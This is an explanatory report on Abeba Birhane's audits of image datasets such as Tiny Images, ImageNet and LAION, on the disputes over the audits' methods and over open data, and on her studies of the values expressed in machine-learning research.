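# Abeba Birhane: her influence on AI research and the main criticisms of her work

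## Who Birhane is, and the audit that led MIT to withdraw an image dataset

Abeba Birhane is an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist who studies what AI systems learn from and whom they harm. She took degrees in psychology and philosophy, then moved to University College Dublin, where she completed a master's in cognitive science and, in 2021, a PhD in the School of Computer Science. She has also worked on AI accountability at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. She leads Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, which she launched in November 2024. One of the lab's published aims is to "challenge and dismantle harmful technologies", and its researchers put the interests of the most marginalised people first.

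Her best-known work concerns training datasets, the collections of examples from which AI systems learn. For a system that recognises images, each example is a picture with a label, such as a photograph of a bicycle labelled "bicycle". Training adjusts the system's internal numbers until its guesses match the labels. The system has no other guide to what the words mean, so if a photograph of a woman is labelled with an insult, it learns to apply that insult to similar pictures. A dataset audit is a systematic check, usually by outsiders, of what a dataset contains and what harm it may cause.

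Researchers who worry about AI fall roughly into two communities. AI safety researchers stress catastrophe and loss of control over powerful systems, while AI ethics researchers stress discrimination, exploitation and concentrated power. Birhane belongs to the second group and looks for harms she thinks AI is already causing.

### The slurs in 80 Million Tiny Images

In the summer of 2020, while Birhane was a doctoral student, she and Vinay Prabhu, chief scientist at the privacy start-up UnifyID, released an audit of the image collections that computer vision researchers used most. Prabhu and Birhane state in *Large image datasets* (2020) that they contributed equally. The conference version that followed in January (Birhane and Prabhu, 2021) lists her first.

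One of their targets was a dataset from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and New York University. *80 million tiny images*, by Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, describes a collection of 79,302,017 pictures from the web, each only 32 by 32 pixels and "loosely labeled" with one of 75,062 nouns. The nouns came from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them that Princeton researchers began compiling in 1985. A program entered each noun into image search engines, shrank the pictures it found, and labeled them with that noun. Nobody checked the nouns for offensive words beforehand or looked through the pictures afterwards.

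A dictionary has to record slurs because people use them, so a program that fetches pictures for every noun in it will also fetch pictures for the slurs. Prabhu and Birhane call this the "WordNet effect". VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported that nearly 2,000 images were labelled with the N-word, and that the program's other labels for pictures of people included "rape suspect" and "child molester".

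The procedure handled this slur exactly as it handled "bicycle". The slur had 2,000 pictures, nearly double the average of about 1,060 per noun, though a tiny share of the collection's 79 million.

Besides Tiny Images, Prabhu and Birhane examined a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent that took its categories from WordNet. The Tencent dataset still contained at least 315 categories that the curators of another dataset, ImageNet, had already marked as unsuitable, including "bad person", "orphan" and "mamma's boy".

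### The census of ImageNet

ImageNet was a more important dataset to audit. It holds more than 14 million images in 21,841 WordNet categories, and a subset of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories became the basis of the standard image recognition contest. A neural network that a Toronto team trained on that subset started the current era of deep learning. Prabhu and Birhane audited the subset, using existing models for the first pass because there were too many images to check by eye.

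One face-detection model found 101,070 people in 83,436 images; another, which covered only the training portion and made more false identifications, found 132,201. By these counts, somewhere between 7 and 11 per cent of the collection showed people, none of whom had agreed to be included. Of the faces that the first model sorted by sex, it classified 73,746 as male, with an average estimated age of 33, and 26,840 as female, with an average of about 26. The authors included these results in a table, but in a footnote they call classifying gender from a photograph scientifically flawed and open to abuse.

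Another model scored every image for sexual content ("NSFW", not safe for work), and the authors averaged the scores by category. Bikini, two kinds of swimsuit, miniskirt and brassiere stood out, with bikini averaging 0.859 on a scale that runs to 1. Volunteers then checked the suspicious images by hand and listed 62 that were pornographic, showed exposed genitals, or were voyeuristic photos taken on beaches or up women's skirts. The authors counted an image as pornographic only if it also carried pornographic text, which probably left some out.

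Birhane and her co-author, Vinay Prabhu, argue that 62 images matter even in a dataset of 1.2 million because the harm falls on the people pictured. To test how exposed those people were, they used commercial search engines that find a face across the web. They could "easily map the victims", most of them women, to real identities, including teachers, medical professionals and academics. They alerted the curators but withheld the names and the location of the images to avoid drawing attention to the victims. This is the most persuasive part of the paper because it shows concretely how an image in a research dataset could lead to blackmail, even if nobody trains a model on it.

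They also criticised a common defence of such collections, that the photographs carried Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work freely. Such a licence covers only copyright, and the photographer can grant it without the knowledge of the person in the photograph.

### Why the creators withdrew the dataset

At the end of June 2020 the three creators of Tiny Images took it offline permanently. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020) reprinted the core of their statement. They apologised and blamed the offensive categories on automated collection from WordNet's nouns. They would not repair the dataset because it was too large and its images were so small that "it can be difficult for people to visually recognize its content". Even if manual inspection were feasible, they said, it would not guarantee the removal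 of every offensive image. They asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. *Tiny Images, Outsized Biases* quotes the moral reason they also gave, that such material alienates "an important part of our community", the people they were trying to bring in.

The practical argument is sound for the pictures but weaker for the labels, because people can read even a list of 75,000 nouns and delete any category whose name is a slur without looking at its images. Prabhu and Birhane had recommended removing the offensive noun categories from Tiny Images, so the creators went further than they had proposed. Removing those categories would still miss voyeuristic photographs filed under harmless words.

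The withdrawal also conflicted with another of the paper's demands, that large datasets be open to the public so that outsiders can audit them. Prabhu and Birhane's main example of a closed dataset was JFT-300M, a Google collection of some 300 million images that nobody outside the company could examine. In 2020 MIT withdrew a dataset that its makers had shared, while JFT-300M, which may well have had the same faults, was unaffected.

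Accounts of what prompted the withdrawal differ in emphasis. Lero, the Irish software research centre where Birhane worked, called it "a direct result" of the research. The Next Web reported that MIT acted after the technology news site The Register alerted the university. According to a footnote in the paper, the curators withdrew the dataset after the press covered the preprint, which is consistent with both accounts. The dataset had been in circulation for more than a decade by then, and the press coverage depended on the audit.

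The audit did not measure whether the labels had done damage through a trained model. Prabhu and Birhane counted what was in the datasets, but did not compare a system trained with the slurs to one trained without them. The Next Web mentioned, alongside the dataset, the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit after a facial recognition error, but offered no evidence that anyone had trained that system on Tiny Images. That seems unlikely, since the dataset's pictures are 32 by 32 pixels. A safer argument for withdrawal concerns the people in the photographs and what it means for a university to distribute a file that attaches slurs to them.

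### What changed at ImageNet

ImageNet's curators had begun their corrections before the audit appeared. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen had also already published a critique of how the dataset classified people, which Prabhu and Birhane rank among the most thorough investigations of its kind. In 2019 the curators reviewed the 2,832 categories for people and concluded that they should remove 2,674 and keep only 158. In March 2021 ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 such categories from the full dataset, a slightly different count, and attributed the decision to the team's own earlier paper. The credit for that change belongs to the curators and the earlier critics, as Prabhu and Birhane acknowledged when they cited the removal as the model for Tiny Images.

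The case for the audit's influence is stronger for the second part of the announcement, which reported that the ImageNet team had marked the faces in the 1,000-category subset and built a version with the faces blurred. Eight months earlier, Prabhu and Birhane had counted the people in those same images and proposed blurring as one of several remedies, citing a contest that had already blurred its images. The announcement names neither of them. The overlap in subject and timing makes some influence plausible, but the evidence supports little more than that.

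The team found that models trained on the blurred images recognised objects with "only marginal loss of accuracy", which addressed one practical worry about such repairs. But the repair was partial, because the removal of categories did not affect the 1,000 used in the contest, including the five where the audit had found its 62 images. Blurring protects a woman photographed on a beach from a face search but does not remove the photograph, and there is no mention of deleting it in the announcement.

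### What a withdrawal achieves

Once a dataset has spread, its makers can do little more than stop distributing it and ask others to do the same. Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, still lists *Tiny Images Dataset* by Torralba, Fergus and Freeman. The main file is 243.62 gigabytes, which is the space the dataset's 79,302,017 colour pictures take up uncompressed, so the copy appears to be complete.

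CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two small datasets that students and researchers still use to test image classifiers, contain pictures taken from Tiny Images. Their creators wrote new labels, so the slurs were not carried over. But CIFAR-100 has categories for men, women, boys, girls and babies, and nobody asked the people pictured for consent. Deleting Tiny Images while continuing to use CIFAR-100 therefore addresses the complaint about language but not the one about consent.

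The creators of the face recognition dataset MegaFace and of DukeMTMC, a collection of surveillance footage from Duke University, also took their datasets down. Researchers who traced the papers citing them found that several derived datasets were still accessible and in use. The stated reason for a withdrawal may also affect whether researchers delete their copies. When the University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020, it said that the associated contest was over and mentioned the burden of maintaining the platform, neither of which gave researchers a reason to delete the data. MIT at least explained what was wrong with its dataset and what people should do about it.

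The withdrawal of Tiny Images probably mattered more as a public judgement on the dataset than as a way of taking it out of use. Birhane continued the argument in her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), which calls ImageNet and similar datasets "a pyrrhic victory for computer vision" and says they helped revive physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. She went on to audit the much larger LAION datasets of images and captions with Prabhu and others.

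### From audits to documentation

Audits find problems after a dataset is released. Documentation should reveal them earlier, because a curator has to read the list of labels to describe it. Such documentation is a published account of how a dataset was made, what it contains and what it is for. Before the 2020 paper, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed "datasheets for datasets" (in 2018), and others had suggested labels modelled on the nutrition facts on food packaging. Prabhu and Birhane presented their own version, the "dataset audit card", as a relative of the datasheet. It states a dataset's goals, collection method and known faults, and their example for ImageNet adds measurements from the census, such as the number of people and the 62 images. They also wanted review boards, like those that vet medical research, to examine large image datasets before release.

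Some places have since made data documentation a legal requirement. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces the disclosure rules in California and the European Union partly to academic advocacy, and cites the nutrition-label proposals. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. Providers must use an official template, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this applies to open-source models too. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* claims that the template's categories of data source are a watered-down version of the think tank's own proposal. Birhane's audits are part of the background to these rules, but these accounts don't identify her as an author of the EU rule.

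Researchers at her lab later helped develop a scheme for grading the summaries, set out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Dick Blankvoort and Harshvardhan Pandit work at the lab and Maximilian Gahntz at Mozilla; Birhane is not an author. The scheme breaks the template down into 242 checks, so that a field asking for the provider's name and contact details, for instance, becomes two. Each check scores 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or useless, and this score is multiplied by a weight for the check's importance. Each check also belongs to one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score, which is meant to capture whether people such as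 artists or data-protection lawyers could act on the summary's contents. The scheme leaves out checks that do not apply and converts the results into percentages and then letter grades from A to F.

In January 2026 the authors could find only four summaries, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded those four and a similar document that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model. The Swiss model Apertus scored highest, with 92.90% for transparency and 97.14% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33.30% and 24.54%. When asked whether it had used public data in training, Microsoft had replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

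Small differences between the scores deserve some caution, because one person scored each document and a second checked the scores, which is weaker than two people scoring independently. The arithmetic is also hard to follow. The paper describes the overall score as an average across sections, but averaging its published section scores for usefulness gives about 83% for the Polish model Bielik and about 70% for Hugging Face's SmolLM. The paper reports 71% and 86%, which reverses their order, so it must apply some further weighting. These problems don't explain Phi-4's poor result, because its document lacked whole sections.

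By the time enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the large developers had started to publish their summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave them a typical grade of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most providers named Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, as a source without giving the version, so nobody can work out which pages the model learned from. No provider listed the websites it had crawled itself, although the template calls for them. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

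The count has since doubled. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running table, stood at 80 summaries at the start of December 2026, 64 of them graded, with another 46 models for which the lab believes the law requires a summary and could find none. A few of the grades:

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
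| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Small and open projects are concentrated at the top, and the companies whose models most people use rank in the middle or lower. The grades measure documentation, so a provider could earn an A+ for a candid and complete description of a dataset full of slurs. A company that trains only on licensed material, as Bria AI does with its image models, scores well partly because the template requires so little information from it. Grading documentation is no substitute for inspecting the data files, as Prabhu and Birhane did in 2020, but outsiders cannot do that for most of the models in the table.

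It is too early to tell whether the grades change anyone's conduct. In August the European Commission used its enforcement powers under the Act for the first time to demand information on copyright and other matters from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The lab has been sharing its findings with the Commission's AI Office, but this doesn't show that the grades prompted the demand. Of the four providers that Blankvoort and colleagues first approached, only the Apertus team had replied when they wrote up the work. The team accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account next time. Its summary for Apertus v1.5 has since received a B+ for transparency, slightly below the A its first summary earned.

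## The LAION audits and the dispute over method and openness

ImageNet and Tiny Images started from a list of nouns. Newer datasets take their labels from alt-text, the image descriptions on web pages that screen readers read aloud to blind users. In August 2021 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-400M, a list of 413 million image links with English captions. OpenAI had trained its CLIP model on 400 million image-caption pairs that it never released. *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* (Schuhmann, 2021) presented LAION's version as a way for outsiders to build comparable models. Until then, the largest open collections held around 10 million pairs.

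CLIP scores how well a text matches an image by converting each into a list of numbers and computing the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is higher for a better match. LAION collected images with alt-text from Common Crawl and dropped every pair that scored below 0.3. It also used CLIP to tag sexual images by comparing each image with category words such as "selfie", "landscape" and "porn". LAION tagged an image "NSFW" if the two closest words were both sexual, "UNSURE" if only one was, and "UNLIKELY" if neither was.

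### Searching and counting in LAION-400M

Within weeks, *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reported that searching for "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty", "mummy" or even "big" on LAION's search page brought up images from pornographic sites, some of them showing rape. LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the dataset was NSFW.

The search page ran on CLIP and might have skewed the results, so the authors also counted captions. They took every caption with "Desi" (a term for South Asian people and things), "nun" or "Latina" and checked whether the caption or the image's web address contained "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" or a common obscenity.

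| Search word | Captions found | With a listed term | Tagged NSFW | Tagged UNSURE | Tagged UNLIKELY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 | 2,291 | 9,327 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 | 863 | 1,623 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 | 5,724 | 4,013 |

The last three columns divide the captions that contained a listed term. Of the 11,782 such captions for "Desi", LAION's filter had marked only 164 as NSFW, which the authors took as a sign that the filter was unreliable. LAION's own test also suggests this. Its team looked at 3,456 samples and found 12 that were NSFW. The filter had caught 4 of these and missed 8, and it had wrongly flagged 73 harmless samples.

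But the word list may have overcounted. "Hot" occurs inside "photo", "shot" and "hotel", and "sex" inside "Essex". The paper describes a simple check for whether the terms "existed" in the caption or address and doesn't say whether they had to be whole words. Many web addresses contain a folder called "photos", so a check that ignored word boundaries would have counted many ordinary pictures. The paper's table doesn't include results for captions with a neutral word, such as "bicycle", which would have shown how many hits the list produces by accident.

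The filter also looked only at the picture, while the word list was checked only against the text. Birhane and her co-authors found many innocent pictures with obscene captions, including pictures of schoolgirls described in terms that paedophiles search for. For such a pair, "UNLIKELY" is the right tag for the picture, even though nobody should train a model on the caption. So the 34% is not an estimate of how many "Desi" images were pornographic, and the 164 doesn't mean that the filter missed nearly all of them. The counts do show that a user who relied on the tag alone would have kept a great deal of suspicious text. Birhane and her co-authors wrote that filtering needs far more sophisticated methods than their string matching.

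They also objected to using CLIP to select the data. When they tested it on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, a caption calling her an astronaut scored 0.28, below LAION's cut-off. A caption calling her a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31, so LAION's filter would have kept only that one. Barack Obama's official portrait gave a similar result with a caption calling him an illegal president born in Kenya. The researchers made up these captions, and the housewife caption correctly mentions Collins's smile and orange suit, which the astronaut caption does not. Those details may have raised its score. The examples show that the filter can score a false caption above a true one, but they don't show that this happened often.

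### Does a bigger dataset contain more hate?

LAION-5B followed in March 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs, including 2.32 billion in its English part, LAION-2B-en. *Into the LAION's Den*, a paper for the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, examined whether the captions had become more hateful as the collection grew. Birhane and Prabhu wrote it with Sang Han, Vishnu Boddeti and Sasha Luccioni.

They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. A classifier called pysentimiento, built to detect misogyny and racism, gave each caption three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The authors then calculated what they named the Hate Content Rate (HCR), the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold P:

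HCR(P) = 100 × (sampled captions scoring above P) ÷ (all sampled captions)

With P at 0.5, and counting a caption if any of its three scores passed, the HCR was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en, a relative rise of about 15%. The paper's headline figure is 12.26%, a more cautious estimate based on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for LAION-400M (0.304%) and the lower end for LAION-2B-en (0.341%). The paper later gives the same two averages for the hateful score alone, so one set seems to be mislabelled. Both labels could be right only if almost no captions passed on the other two scores without also passing on the hateful one.

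An HCR of 0.344% implies about 8 million flagged captions across LAION-2B-en, compared with some 1.2 million in LAION-400M. Most of the increase comes from the newer dataset's size, since it would still have contained about 6.9 million at LAION-400M's rate.

The gap between the two rates is too consistent across the datasets' files to be a sampling accident, but it is much less clear whether size caused it. A random fifth of LAION-2B-en would have about the same HCR as the whole, so more data raises the rate only if the added data is worse. Birhane and colleagues suggest it might have been worse because LAION may have drawn on poorer parts of Common Crawl and had lowered the CLIP cut-off for English captions from 0.3 to 0.28. In 2021 Schuhmann had written that 0.28 "seemed okay in many cases" but that LAION preferred to be conservative. *Models all the way*, Knowing Machines' investigation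 of LAION-5B, argues that this threshold affects which images the dataset contains more than anything else does.

LAION's files list the similarity score of every pair, so anyone could easily test the effect of the cut-off by dropping the pairs between 0.28 and 0.3 and recalculating the HCR. The paper's main text reports no such test, and two datasets are too few to separate the effect of size from that of other differences between them. The paper's claim that "scale exacerbates hateful content" is therefore too strong. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that LAION's larger collection was somewhat worse than its smaller one, perhaps because LAION had loosened its standards.

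The classifier is another weakness. It gave a hate score of 0.902 to a headline about Biden's spending going to illegal immigrants, which many readers would call partisan rather than hateful. Small errors matter when the rates are this low, since wrongly flagging one ordinary caption in 500 would account for about 200 of the 298 hits per 100,000. If the classifier made the same errors in both datasets, the gap between them would remain, but if the new data simply had more political headlines, the extra errors would appear as a rise in hate. The authors concede that they know of no research on how well the classifier works on varieties of English or particular topics, and they ask others to repeat the study with different classifiers. The main text doesn't compare the classifier's scores for alt-text with human judgements.

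Their finding about filters is easier to accept. By then LAION gave each image in LAION-2B-en an NSFW score from 0 to 1 and advised users to filter at 0.5. Among images scoring above 0.5, 6.25% of captions passed the threshold for hate, compared with 0.24% among those below. The image filter therefore removed a disproportionate share of the hateful text but left some behind, including captions about sexual violence against women attached to inoffensive pictures. Their proposal to filter text and images together follows from this result.

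### Faces and the label "criminal"

Counting captions doesn't show what a model learns from them, so Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested models that other researchers had trained on the two LAION datasets. They presented the paper, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). The researchers also speculate that LAION lowered its cut-off to get past 5 billion pairs.

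The test used 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Dataset, whose subjects agreed to take part, were paid and chose their own race and gender from a short list. All wear the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. A model matched each face to one of eight descriptions, which were "a photo of a human being" and seven versions that replaced "human being" with "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". Those seven labels came from OpenAI's own bias test for CLIP, and the authors added "human being".

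The paper's 14 models are versions of five designs, and only three of those designs had versions trained on both datasets. The table shows the percentage of men that each of the three labelled "criminal" when trained on LAION-400M and when trained on LAION-2B-en.

| Model | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (small) | 89 → 49 | 84 → 38 | 63 → 27 | 42 → 10 |
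| ViT-B-32 (small) | 99 → 80 | 98 → 51 | 89 → 33 | 89 → 10 |
| ViT-L-14 (large) | 12 → 77 | 2 → 71 | 8 → 61 | 0 → 29 |

With more training data, both small models applied the label much less often, while the large model applied it much more often. The abstract reports the large model's increases for Black and Latino men as 65% and 69%, but these are percentage points. The corresponding decreases it reports for the small models, 20 and 47, apply only to ViT-B-32.

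In the paper's chart of all eight labels, the large model mostly switched from one insulting label to another for Black and Latino men. Among Black men, "criminal" rose by about 63 points, while "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" rose by 1. The pattern was nearly the same among Latino men. The large model's results did get worse for women, with its use of "human being" falling by 56 points for white women, 41 for Latina women and 15 for Black women.

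The small models did not simply improve either. After training on more data, ViT-B-32 used "criminal" less for everyone, but its gap between Black and white men grew from about 10 points to 46. A company that checked only the average would have missed this, which is a good argument for Birhane's kind of audit, whether or not the claim about scale is right.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels, another wording or another model could end up "trivially flipping the results", and that the length of training and other settings they did not control probably mattered too. They defend their method on the grounds that they copied OpenAI's published procedure and still found serious bias. That defence supports their finding of bias but not their broader conclusion that racial stereotypes get worse as datasets grow, because only one of the three designs showed the rise in "criminal"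 labels. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, still described the role of training data in producing such biases as unclear. To investigate it, they marked people throughout the dataset with more than 276 million boxes.

### Open data and permissive licences

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) defends the dataset by pointing out that OpenAI and Google trained models on collections of up to 6.6 billion image-text pairs that outsiders could not examine. When such a model produces bad output, independent researchers can't check whether the data is the cause. LAION therefore tagged much of the offensive material it found and left it in, so that researchers could study it and users could decide what to remove.

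Schuhmann and colleagues cite the 2021 audit among the findings that motivated better tagging of inappropriate content in LAION-5B. The dataset's datasheet, *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, credits Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe with opening the discussion of the dataset's limitations. It warns that putting a model trained on the uncurated data into production is "neither safe nor responsible". This is a much clearer case of influence than ImageNet's blurred faces, because the people who changed the dataset named the audit as a reason.

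Birhane agrees with LAION about openness. In 2021 she and her co-authors commended the release of LAION-400M for "providing a window into this world", and thought the big companies' datasets almost certainly had the same issues. They opposed withdrawing the dataset because others, such as MIT's, had kept circulating after withdrawal and researchers had so few of this size to study. In the later LAION papers, Birhane and her co-authors repeat that audits like theirs depend on access to the data.

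She objects to the terms of the release. LAION told people to use its links and captions only for research, but distributed them under a Creative Commons licence (CC-BY 4.0) that allows commercial use. The 2021 paper asked for a restrictive, non-commercial research licence. In its datasheet, LAION agrees with the paper and authorises the dataset for "purely academic endeavors", but a few pages later it again gives the licence as CC-BY 4.0. LAION's warnings were sincere and specific, but they had no force because the licence permitted the uses they ruled out. Schuhmann and colleagues also cite the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on parts of LAION-5B, as part of the evidence that the dataset is useful. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, was one of LAION's sponsors.

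She also objects to who has to clean the dataset. LAION told donors that every $5,000 would add at least a billion image-text pairs. Checking that many pairs costs far more, and ImageNet's curators had struggled to clean fewer than 15 million images. Birhane and her co-authors describe nausea and headaches from looking through LAION-400M, and they worked away from their offices to avoid exposing colleagues to the images. Some of the work also falls to the people pictured, whom LAION never notified. In its datasheet, LAION suggests that they look for pictures of themselves with the search tool, then ask the host website to delete the picture or ask LAION to remove the link.

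In their 2021 paper, Birhane and her co-authors ask whether an organisation should release a dataset that it can't clean. They recognise that if it shouldn't, perhaps only large companies could build such datasets, and those companies are the least likely to let outsiders inspect them. They leave the question open. LAION argues that many outsiders will find the faults in an open dataset and help to fix them. How well this works depends on how long the faults stay in circulation before they are fixed.

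### The withdrawal and return of LAION-5B

On 19 December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to known or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION (2023) announced the same day that it was taking its datasets down. Thiel deserves the credit for this. Two years earlier, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had warned that LAION-400M included illegal images of sexual abuse and asked how many such images of minors anyone would accept in a dataset of a billion, but they had not traced or counted the links.

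LAION (2024) reports that it compared its dataset with more than 16 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with others from Thiel. These hashes are short codes computed from known abuse images or their addresses, and they let a program recognise an image without anyone opening it. LAION removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. It calls this an upper bound on the number of links to material the organisations knew of, because many of the links were probably already dead. It also removed about 65 million pairs that combined a very high NSFW score with suspicious keywords, and published the result as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024. A stricter version leaves out 176 million pairs.

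LAION complained that it had learned of the report from Bloomberg only a day before publication, though Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Telling the maintainers first is normal practice with security flaws and would have let them act sooner. But the links had been public since the spring of 2022, and LAION was responsible for most of that delay. It had released the data with filters it designed itself, and in 2024 it admitted that current filters alone can't guarantee protection. It now recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web use the hash lists.

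Both sides can cite this episode in their favour. Thiel could inspect LAION-5B because it was open, while nobody outside OpenAI or Google could inspect those companies' datasets. But LAION-5B had circulated for more than 20 months, and LAION could only urge people with copies to delete or clean them. The outcome, a cleaner dataset that researchers can still use, is close to what Birhane and her co-authors had proposed in 2021. People must now state their affiliation and agree to use Re-LAION-5B for research before they can download it, though its Apache 2.0 licence still allows commercial use.

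In August 2026 LAION released another large dataset on stricter terms. Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues' *LAION Big Video Dataset* provides 1.3 billion video links "exclusively for research purposes and not for commercial use". Staff review each request for one part of the dataset by hand, according to its Hugging Face download page, *BVD-A-1.7M*. These terms are much like those the 2021 audit asked for, although copyright may be the main reason for them, since LAION reports that 97% of the videos come from YouTube. LAION still argues that closed companies hold too much of this kind of data, and it still leaves researchers who use the dataset to measure and report its biases.

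## Her influence on FAccT, on African perspectives and on public debate

Besides datasets, Birhane has examined the research papers that define what counts as progress in AI. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read 100 of the field's most cited papers to find out what their authors thought worth achieving. The six researchers contributed equally, and the study won a Distinguished Paper Award at FAccT.

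### What machine-learning papers value

Birhane and her co-authors took the most cited papers from NeurIPS and from ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked every sentence that presented some property as desirable. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights, coded ten papers together, and added new values as they found them. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

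Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. About 68% mentioned no social need, and only 4% carefully explained how the work would meet one. One paper discussed possible harm, another mentioned it, and the remaining 98 did not mention it.

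Among the most-cited papers, the share with an author from a big technology company rose from 13% in 2008/09 to 47% in 2018/19. Counting companies of every size, it rose from 24% to 55%. Corporate authors were less common across all papers. An earlier automated count, which Birhane and her co-authors cite, found them on 30% of ICML papers and 35% of NeurIPS papers in 2019.

Reading by hand picks up values that a keyword search would miss, but the results depend on the reader. The coders agreed well on how the values ranked but only moderately on which ones a given paper expressed (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the order of the top values is more reliable than their exact percentages. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that the figure for performance was 87% in a 2021 version of the study, nine points lower than in the final version.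 Birhane and her co-authors merged closely related values into larger categories, which may explain some of the difference.

Highly cited papers show what the field rewards, which may differ from what most researchers do. Leaving out harms also matters more in some papers than in others. One paper in the sample offers a faster way to project a list of numbers onto a geometric region, and it's hard to say what harms it should have discussed. Others deal with swapping faces or identifying people in images, where the omission is much harder to excuse. All 100 papers came out before NeurIPS began requiring broader impact statements in 2020, so the 98% figure doesn't describe current practice.

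The study's largest claim is that these values, as researchers currently apply them, concentrate power. Of the papers that valued efficiency, only 15% valued needing few resources, while many presented efficiency as a way to build bigger systems, which favours whoever can afford the biggest ones. But a method that halves the cost of training a model halves it for a small university too. Coding the text shows what reasons researchers give, and finding out who benefited would take a different kind of study.

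Other researchers have taken up the question. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends it well beyond machine learning by using software to label abstracts. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labelling and found that it favoured the values that are easiest to spot. The follow-up work shows that they have influenced how people study computer science, but it doesn't show that machine-learning researchers now choose their projects differently.

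### Turning the method on AI ethics

In the same year Birhane helped to examine her own research community. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) analysed 526 papers published from 2018 to 2021 at FAccT and AIES, another conference on AI and ethics. They classed a paper as concrete if it dealt with an existing technology or particular groups of people, and as abstract if it relied on thought experiments or treated fairness mainly as mathematics. They found that 52% were concrete. They also graded how seriously each paper treated unequal harm, and found that 40% didn't mention it and another 31% mentioned it only in passing.

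At FAccT, 25% of papers ignored unequal harm, compared with 50% at AIES. Across both conferences, the share of papers ignoring it fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021, while the share that dealt with it in substance rose from 12% to 37%. The study's conclusion that the field's treatment of marginalised groups "remained shallow" therefore fits 2018 better than 2021, though most papers in 2021 still did not deal with unequal harm in substance.

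They illustrated the gap they saw with papers about COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. After the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in the software's predictions, many researchers used the data to test fairer ways of predicting. Few asked why the justice system treats some communities as more criminal, or whether a better prediction would still do harm.

The coders agreed almost perfectly, with kappas above 0.9, but this only means that they applied a shared standard consistently. Their most debatable grade was "inadequate", which they added partway through and gave to a mathematical model of affirmative action in college admissions. The paper stated openly that it did not try to correct for historical forces. Birhane and her co-authors think that leaving out history risks making such work "anti-equity". Someone who uses simplified models to isolate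 one effect at a time would probably grade the paper differently.

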